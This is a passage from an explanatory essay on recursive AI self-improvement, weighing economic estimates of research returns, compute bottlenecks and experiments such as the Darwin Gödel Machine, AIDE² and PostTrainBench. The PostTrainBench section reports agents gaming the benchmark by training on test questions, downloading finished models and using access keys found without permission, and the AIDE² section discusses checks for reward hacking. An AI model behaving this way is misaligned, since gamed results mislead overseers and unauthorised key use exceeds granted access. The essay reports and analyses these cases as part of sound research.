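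The other half of the argument, about many parties, mainly concerns who would benefit, since an entire industry could still accelerate. AI development has also become more concentrated than Hanson's picture suggests. According to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, two or perhaps three companies are consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Hanson himself also thought that tools improve fastest when they help one another strongly and in short cycles. Automated AI research would meet both conditions if it worked.

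### Friction inside AI companies

In his essay, Lambert argues from the practice of training models. He agrees that models are becoming central to their own development, and in 2026 he expected a year or more of rapid progress. But he predicts that, in retrospect, the trend will look more linear than exponential. A runaway loop has to be closed, produce bigger gains each time, and keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, and he calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

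One source of friction is that AI can automate only a narrow range of research. An agent can lower a model's test loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen) because a program can score every attempt. However, users do not always find a model with lower loss more useful, and a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that AutoML, a field that promised to automate the design of neural networks when he was a doctoral student, never changed how he worked.

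The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers this kind of objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He argues that AI research has many measures of general progress that a program can check, such as test loss, the number of open mathematical problems a model solves, or how quickly it masters a new video game. Methods that improve one measure have also tended to improve others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for writing and images.

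Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel was answering, had objected that finding a measure no model can game is most of the work. This is the harder problem, and a list of measures does not solve it. Patel's examples do show that a model can do very well where results are easy to check. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos. AI research probably includes both work that is easy to check and work that is not.

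Lambert's second source of friction is diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents on different parts of a problem. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose the same solutions. In the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, diminishing returns of this kind mean that λ, the exponent on research labour, is low. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1.40 and ideas got harder to find at the assumed rate, r would be about 0.5 and fully automated research would slow down.

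One objection is that agents could assign tasks to other agents, which would remove the human manager from the process. Interconnects predicts that AI managers will soon run into the same problem. That may be true of copies of one model, but a better model could come up with better tasks. The argument is therefore stronger against gains from running more copies than against gains from building better models.

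The remaining source of friction is competition for resources within a company. Early gains come from local experiments that cost less than a million dollars a day, but training a leading model can take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and managers will not let an AI control that much without supervision. Lambert does not consider this a large source of friction, and managers could choose to remove it.

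By September, when he published *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), Lambert had accepted that AI would soon make designing and testing experiments ten times as fast. He did not expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition, because people would still have to understand the results. If experiments made up 90% of the work, research as a whole would go about five times as fast. He wrote that fundamental breakthroughs from an AI's own imagination would change his mind. He also reported that others in the field disagree about when AI will make AI researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said about two years, while Charlie O'Neill said five to ten, because researchers would still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next.

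### Automated tasks and actual progress

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society as a tool that people control and adopt over time, and they reject the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species. In a keynote published in July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that this framework applies unless and until something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. The framework is therefore not evidence that no such break will come. It also deals largely with how AI affects the economy, and an AI company's research could accelerate for some time before its products changed much outside the company.

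In a September 2026 note, written after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing, Narayanan argued that people were conflating several different things. A company can delegate a task to AI without automating it, automate every task without automating the process that connects them, and automate that process without making faster progress. Faster progress need not amount to recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

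Narayanan's main evidence comes from software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and he reports that they release software only moderately faster, with no clear benefit to users so far. He expects AI research to follow the same course. People can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify, which leaves them with the essential work between tasks that is hard to specify. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI could make this worse if everybody relies on similar models that produce similar ideas.

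The software example is good evidence against expecting an immediate jump, and it fits the arithmetic of the 100-hour project. It is weaker evidence about where automation will stop. Neural networks learn many things that nobody has specified, including how to write a readable paragraph, so a task is not permanently out of reach just because it is hard to specify. If AI also learned the work between the tasks, this bottleneck would be temporary.

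Narayanan also expects people to stay involved because he thinks they should. He considers the human bottleneck essential for keeping control of AI and suggests that governments regulate fully closed research loops. He also welcomes OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. Such a bottleneck could last as long as people wanted, but it would limit companies' conduct rather than AI's capabilities, so any company that ignored it might move faster than the rest.

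### Erdil's odds

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who previously helped run Epoch AI, is a sceptic who quantifies his doubts. He discussed them with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November 2026. Erdil said they mainly disagree about an explosion driven by software alone, in which better AI uses fixed resources so much more efficiently that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months.

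Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years and says the evidence is not sufficient for high confidence. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn would then disappear fairly quickly.

These estimates combine the chance that AI research becomes fully automated in time with the chance that progress then explodes. Someone who gave full automation by 2029 a 40% chance, and an explosion after it a 50% chance, would get 20% overall. People can therefore give a low estimate because they expect automation to take longer, even if they don't believe the loop will weaken. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so delay may explain much of his scepticism.

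His expectations also seem to have moved. The opening part of Patel's earlier interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Full automation may not be quite the same milestone, but 2040 is less than half as far away. Both men told Patel that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even the lower one was high enough for governments to need a plan.

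## Do systems that change their own tools, code or training keep improving?

Thorstad and Lambert expect the gains from self-improvement to shrink as the loop repeats. Researchers can test this on a small scale by letting an AI system edit itself, scoring the result, and having the edited system make the next change. Most of these experiments change only the scaffold, because training a new model for every attempt would cost far too much. A few let AI systems work on training.

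### From proof to trial and error

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It makes a change only after proving mathematically that the change is useful. According to *Goedel Machines*, the program measures usefulness by its present goals, so it would not replace them with false ones that promise large rewards. It also cannot make improvements that it cannot prove useful.

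That rule excludes nearly every change an engineer would want to make to a real AI system. For example, nobody can prove that a new testing tool will help an agent built on a language model, because a tool that helps the agent in one set-up may hinder it in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to rely on experiments rather than proof.

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) already relied on testing instead of proof in 2023. STOP is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and its developers also had it improve its own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out in their paper on introspection that it checks a change only by measuring performance on outside tests. Later systems do the same, so their results depend heavily on who sets the test and how hard it is to game.

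### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a single coding agent. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. The model inside it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change. Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
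2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive. If not, the system discards it.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two public tests. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes problems in existing Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% over a run of about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The full-test result is the better guide, because the system chose its winner by its results on those 50 tasks and the winner was probably a little lucky on them.

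Most of the new features were sensible engineering. The agents learned to view part of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one, and take earlier attempts into account. The best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked, but it was still behind the best commercial ones.

The researchers tested whether the improvements helped the system make further ones by running a version in which the original agent made every change. The new agents could still get better at coding, but the agent editing them stayed the same. Their scores rose early and soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. The same model wrote the changes in both versions, so the difference came from the code around it. A version without the archive also did worse, because one bad change made all the later ones harder.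 The archive let the full system recover from such changes. For example, two ancestors of its best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, had scored lower than their own parents.

The researchers also tested other models in both the original scaffold and the best scaffold developed from it. The table shows the share of SWE-bench tasks each combination solved.

| Model inside | Original scaffold | Best scaffold found |
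|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the original scaffold, but 9.5 points better in the improved scaffold. The original scaffold was therefore a bottleneck of the kind François Chollet described, and the system removed it by changing its own tools. The much smaller gain with o3-mini suggests some of the changes suited Claude in particular.

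The gains also carried over, unevenly, to the other test. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. The agent developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the original agent scored 20%.

People chose the model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents, and these stayed fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities limit what such a system can achieve, and leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

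### Later systems that rewrite their own code

Several successors search for better scaffolds more efficiently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its whole line of descent because a high-scoring agent does not always have high-scoring descendants, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents a system that compares evidence from different tasks and lineages before making a change. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience, and the weakest of the system's top five agents scored 58.3%, against 56.7% for the DGM's best, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The same paper reports, however, that the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which edits all of its own code, reached "Agent Framework Saturation", meaning that changes to the scaffold stopped helping.

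*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built at the company Weco AI that comes closer to AI research than these coding agents do. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the code of a second agent, which runs on Gemini 3 Flash. The second agent then trains models, writes algorithms for optimisation problems and improves the scaffolds of other agents. Every version of the second agent has the same budget, so a larger budget cannot explain an improvement. AIDE² accepts a rewrite only if the resulting solutions do better on data withheld from the second agent.

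In eight days without human help, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average score on its tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four tests not used in the run, including one in weather forecasting.

Successful rewrites seem to have become harder to find. Two of the first six proposals succeeded, but the next five successes took 79 proposals, and none of the last 14 succeeded. The final version did best on two of the four outside tests, and a version from step 47 did best on the other two, so the later changes did not help consistently. Two further runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites. These numbers are small, but they fit Thorstad's view that people, or in this case agents, find the easy improvements first.

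The accepted changes made better use of the same model. The original agent always refined its highest-scoring solution and reread its full history each time. The final version divided its effort among five strategies and read a short summary instead, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter. But one new rule for choosing solutions didn't affect any choices when the researchers replayed it on the outside tests.

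A system that selects for high scores may learn to raise the score without doing the intended job, which researchers call reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this by having the agents write faster code for graphics processors and then using that code in real training programs. The original agent's apparent gains did not carry over as expected in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for the final version and 39% for the engineers' agent. Reward hacking therefore probably does not account for most of the gains on the main tasks.

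### AI that works on training

Changes to training can improve a system beyond what a frozen model allows. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's coding agent of the same name, built for scientific and algorithmic discovery. The agent uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. People choose the program and the test.

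Google uses one of those programs to multiply large tables of numbers when it trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve made the program 23% faster. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law explains the difference. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own running time. If that saving was 1% of total training time, the routine originally took up about 5% of the total, so even an instantaneous version would have saved only about 5%. Small savings can add up, but halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%.

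This was a feedback loop, since Gemini helped to train later versions of Gemini more cheaply. But a 1% saving is too small to make the next AlphaEvolve noticeably better at finding savings. The time saved for engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that days of automated experiments replaced weeks of expert work on such routines. Gains can also be much larger in other programs. Google DeepMind (2026) later reported that the software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make its models of atomic forces train and run about four times as fast.

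*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a broader task than speeding up a routine. They had to carry out post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small base model, a test to improve it on, one graphics processor and ten hours. It had to find its own data and write its own training code. The study used four base models and seven tests, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and medicine.

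In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 began training a model on about 200,000 examples for a programming test. The training ran out of time after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a problem with a missing file and trained again. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, for less than five dollars in model fees, not counting the cost of the processor.

In the March version of the paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official assistants that companies had built from the same base models averaged 51.1%. The base models averaged 18.1% without further training when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, so part of what the agents' training taught the models was probably how to format an answer.

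Agents did much better on narrow targets. One agent trained a Gemma model to use software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent could concentrate on this one skill, while Google had to make its model good at many things. This supports Lambert's point that such gains can be narrow.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished assistant instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. The researchers used a language model to look for the first two kinds of cheating and gave those agents the base model's score. A company that automated its research would need similar checks, because a research loop that rewards cheating could show improvement where there was none.

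The best scores on the test have risen over time, although some newer models did worse than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. The version of *PostTrainBench* for the machine learning conference ICML gives a best score of 27.9%. By November 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had reached 36.4% in a somewhat different set-up, with a weaker processor but useful data already downloaded. The scores rose because companies released better models, not because agents had trained themselves.

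The DeepSeek result comes from *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), in which Gao, Yu and colleagues trained models to be better at training other models. They turned published research into 281 practice tasks and recorded stronger models working on them. They kept 324 sessions in which the agent had avoided common mistakes and produced a better model. After learning from these records, a Qwen model improved from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% under the same conditions.

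So developers can build the skill of training models into a model's weights instead of supplying it through a scaffold. But the experiment had only one round, and the lessons came from stronger models, so it shows that a weaker model can catch up. An experiment showing that the process can continue would need the improved model to produce the lessons for a still better one.

### Better performance and better improvement

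Liu and colleagues call self-improvement recursive only if the improver also gets better, so the results above are limited evidence of recursive self-improvement. The main AIDE² run improved the research agent, but the improver stayed the same. PostTrainBench measures how well an agent trains another model, and the agent itself does not change.

The DGM partly avoids this problem because the agent that solves coding tasks also edits its own code, so getting better at coding should help it edit itself. The two skills overlap much less outside programming. An agent that gets better at reviewing papers, for example, has not necessarily become better at editing itself. The DGM also used a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what each agent should improve next.

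*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both. The model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. Over 100 rounds, hyperagents learned to predict whether a conference would accept a paper and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. They correctly predicted the decision for 71% of new papers, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. When the researchers prevented the meta agent from changing, the typical run made no progress on paper review.

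The hyperagents had added a record of past scores and a memory for ideas about what had worked. To test whether such changes made them better at improving on tasks in general, the researchers moved them to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better task agent. The table shows the typical gain in the share of correct grades.

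| Parts carried over from earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the DGM produced no gain, even when people had adapted them by hand to the earlier tasks. This is good evidence that a system can learn a general skill for making improvements.

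The size of the gain is misleading, though. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so an improver that noticed this mistake could gain a lot quickly. The advantage of earlier experience also seems to fade. In a longer comparison where the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% after 200 rounds and those without it reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

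Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar comparison, which they call an ignition test. They replaced the engineers' agent as the improver with the agent from step 47 of their run. Each improver started from the same code and had three runs of 50 steps. The new improver reached an average score of 0.780, and the engineers' agent reached 0.782. The new improver got close to its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but they consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. Both averages are also very close to the original run's 0.778, which may mean that this model and these tasks leave little room for further improvement.

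*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. Its system, MetaRSI-v1, can create training data from its own experience, edit its scaffold and train its own weights. It also chooses the order of these steps and can revise the rule it uses to choose. The same model plays every role, so the gains cannot come from a stronger teacher.

Liu and colleagues report that MetaRSI-v1 gained 7.2 points in its second round with the revised rule and 4.9 without it, from the same starting point and with the same budget. The budget excluded the resources used to revise the rule. After five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7 points, but the gain from each further round shrank in both versions. A system can therefore become better at improving itself and still slow down if the difficulty of the remaining improvements grows faster than its skill.

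### The claim that every experiment soon levels off

El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that every experiment designed to test recursive self-improvement had shown "modest gains over one or two cycles followed by rapid plateauing and convergence". This claim was too strong even then, because half a year earlier Zhang, Hu and colleagues had published a run in which the best agent descended from one created in round 56. AIDE² has since found an improvement at step 85.

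His examples also do not show systems changing themselves. He says that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models stopped gaining after a few more steps of reasoning, but a model that thinks longer about an answer does not change itself. He adds that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 16.1 points in 2021 and only 3.6 in 2025, although research spending had grown almost fivefold. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so yearly gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

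El Louadi has better support for his claim that no system has shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. In all of the experiments above, people chose the tasks and how to score them, and in most they also chose a model that could not change. Hyperagents states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang offer an explanation for why such loops level off. They build on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. They propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. To cross it, a system would need a description of itself complete enough to simulate how it works and what a change would do. They argue that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", because they can monitor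 some of their own behaviour but lack full access to the weights and processes that produce it.

Sceptics cite several failures. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answers, but the answers stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often cannot find their mistakes and sometimes make their answers worse. Models trained repeatedly on text from earlier models also produce less varied text, a process known as model collapse.

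These failures show that a model has trouble improving when it is the only judge of its own work, but not that it needs to understand itself. AlphaGo Zero became far better than any person at Go without a description of its own weights, because it could learn from who won under the rules of the game. Likewise, AIDE² could discard 92 failed rewrites because testing identified them. Introspection would let a system predict which changes will work and so waste fewer attempts. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call it a possible requirement for complete, autonomous self-improvement, which a company with good tests and human researchers does not need.

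The loop needs a reliable outside test, which limits where it can work. Tan and colleagues examined 45 recent systems and found that 69% improve against something a computer can check, such as a program's output or an answer key. In a wider count of 55 working loops, only two were in fields where checking takes a physical procedure or expert judgement, one in robotics and one in a narrow area of law. The count had more than doubled in August 2026, but all of the new loops used a program, an answer key or a simulation as the test. Much of AI research has tests of this kind, but these systems provide much less evidence about whether abilities such as legal or medical judgement would improve along with it.

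### What a compounding result would look like

To tell whether a system keeps improving, researchers would need two measurements, and MetaRSI-v1 shows why one is not enough. For the first, they would give the old and new versions of the improver the same starting agent and budget, then see which one improves the agent more on the same hidden tests. They would repeat this for several generations, each time with the latest improver.

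Comparing a system with its first successor isn't enough to show whether improvement will keep growing or level off. Suppose the original system can cut the cost of a research task by 10%, and its successor can cut it by 12%. The next two generations might manage 14.4% and 17.3%, each a fifth more than the last, or they might manage 13% and 13.5%, with almost no further increase after that. No experiment so far has run for enough generations to tell these two cases apart.

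The second test follows one system through successive rounds. Each round starts from the latest agent, after the easy improvements have been made. If every round cut costs by the same percentage for the same budget, the gains would compound at a steady rate. For progress to accelerate, the percentage would have to rise, or the rounds would have to become cheaper or shorter. MetaRSI-v1 passed the first test for one generation but failed the second test because its gains shrank from round to round.

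A convincing experiment would also have to let the system train its successor's weights, because a frozen model may limit progress in a way that an AI company does not face. It would need a measure without a maximum, such as the cost of reaching a given result, so that gains could not shrink merely because scores were nearing the top of the scale. The budget would have to include failed attempts and testing, which can cost more than writing the changes. In AIDE², testing each rewrite was the main expense, and Srikanth and colleagues could not afford enough runs to determine which of two improvers was better.

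## Are the returns to AI research high enough when computing power is fixed?

Experiments on systems that edit themselves have been too short to show whether the gains compound. Economists use a longer record, a decade or more of human research on AI software, to estimate r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, fully automated progress speeds up, provided the company doesn't need more chips.

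Past data provide little evidence about the returns to AI research when computing power is fixed, because they come from a period when researchers had far more computing power to experiment with each year.

### What past research yielded

Ho and Whitfill estimated r in two ways. The first covered computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. For each field, they used the number of papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with published estimates of how quickly the field's algorithms became more efficient. The central estimates of r ran from about 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the three fields extended below 1.

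For the second estimate they looked at OpenAI after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. About two-thirds of OpenAI's research money went on computing power, so that input gets two-thirds of the weight:

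r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The weights come from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing. Ho and Whitfill put the computing share between 59% and 75%, and r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 across that range.

Neither method estimates r for a company whose chips are fixed. Automation would add researchers but not chips. If the weights in the formula also describe how much each input contributes, doubling the researchers alone would raise research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), and r would fall to a third of its value.

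| Basis of the estimate | Central r | 90% interval | r with fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.63 |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | not given | 0.32 |

On this assumption the loop would fade in every case. It could sustain itself only if the original r were above 3, which is near the top of the interval for language models.

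Dividing by three may be too harsh. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but it can also run twice as many experiments of a given quality. Both inputs then grow, so there is no reason for a penalty. This argument assumes that experiments of the old size still teach researchers something, which fails if each new idea has to be tested in a run close to the size of the company's largest models.

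### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labor and computing power can replace each other. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies use about σ% more computing power per employee. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion.

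When σ is below 1, computing power and research labor are complements, and even an unlimited number of AI researchers cannot raise research effort above a limit set by the available computing power. Acceleration can then continue indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

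The study uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, pay rose, computing power became much cheaper, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The first version of the model gives a σ of 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in pay relative to the price of computing power goes with about 28% more computing power per employee. Employees and computing power therefore look like good substitutes.

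The second version counts experiments near the size of a leading model, which have become more expensive. If computing power halves in price while the largest training runs grow tenfold, an experiment on that scale costs five times as much. Companies would be expected to replace such experiments with more staff if they could, but they spent a growing share of their money on the experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments rises too.

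Data from the same companies and years support opposite conclusions, depending on whether we assume that researchers need a quantity of computing power or a number of large experiments. If the first assumption were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not change σ, but it changes σ greatly. The estimate under the first assumption is also not very robust, since it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

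The second version has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every company and year, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.

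Even if the inputs are complements, how strongly they depend on each other matters a great deal. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, fitting a year's progress into 12 days. The table uses the same formula to show the most that unlimited research labour could add to research effort at other values of σ.

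| σ | Computing power is half of research costs | Computing power is two-thirds of research costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

The pace of research could therefore explode before reaching a limit if σ is slightly below 1, but not if it is near zero. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are too far apart to establish which row describes AI research.

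Automated researchers might also raise the limit themselves. In the second version, the limit is the number of useful experiments a company can run, which depends on how well its researchers can predict the results of a large run from small ones. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant. If automated researchers steadily improved at it, the number of useful experiments would grow without new chips.

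### Gains that appear only at large scale

Growing computing power may also have inflated r by affecting the kind of discoveries researchers made. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer gives large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Counting the whole gain as software progress therefore includes improvement that also required more chips. Davidson adds that each new scale of hardware may have brought its own easy discoveries, because nobody had tried to develop algorithms for it before. He lowers his own estimate of r because a fixed stock of chips would leave no new scale to explore.

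Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the first idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. According to Tadepalli's summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year over eleven years, came from changes that would have helped at any size.

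Basing r on that 9% is too pessimistic. It would put r at about 0.1, far too low to sustain the loop, but a company that stopped buying chips could keep training at today's scale on the chips it owns, and all past discoveries keep their value at that scale. The outcome depends on how many more improvements are available there.

Cunningham and colleagues show how progress could run out. In their extreme case, capability equals training computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power. With 100 units of computing power, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless the company gets more chips.

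They also give a more hopeful reading of the same evidence. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A company that didn't expect to get more chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The evidence doesn't show how well this would work, because no leading company has had to try it.

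Other errors make the estimates of r too low. OpenAI borrows ideas from universities, where the number of researchers and the supply of chips probably grow more slowly than at AI companies. Counting that work would lower the growth of inputs and so raise r. For example, if total research effort had grown at a rate of 0.8 instead of 1.15, the OpenAI estimate would rise from 0.96 to about 1.4. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

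Better data does not necessarily give a higher estimate of r. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of 0.83 for computer chess, where ratings provide a detailed record of progress. But chess programs are very different from language models, so this is only weak evidence about AI companies.

### How much better research each new model must bring

A different approach is to ask how much each new model helps its developers. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop sustains itself if

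return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the same r as before. They set it at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental computing power have all roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The middle term then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each point must make research at least 15% or so more productive. At that rate, 4.5 points nearly double research effort, which is what the next doubling of efficiency requires when r is 1.

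They then compare this threshold with reported productivity gains at Anthropic. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well short of the 15% threshold.

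The survey figure is probably too high, which would widen the gap. Research also speeds up by less than the engineers do, because labour is only part of what it needs. But 9% is an average over a period in which models became much more useful. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent gain would be 19% a point, and the loop would already be past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

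The threshold is also uncertain, because r depends on how fast efficiency has grown, and published estimates of that vary widely. Gundlach's team found that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. Anson Ho and colleagues, who introduced the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated about sixfold. They also estimated that software accounts for slightly more of the growth in capability than computing power does. Ho's later estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about tenfold for the whole process of building a model. The table shows what each estimate would mean if research inputs still tripled every year and nothing else in the formula changed.

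| Growth in efficiency per year | r | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7.3% |

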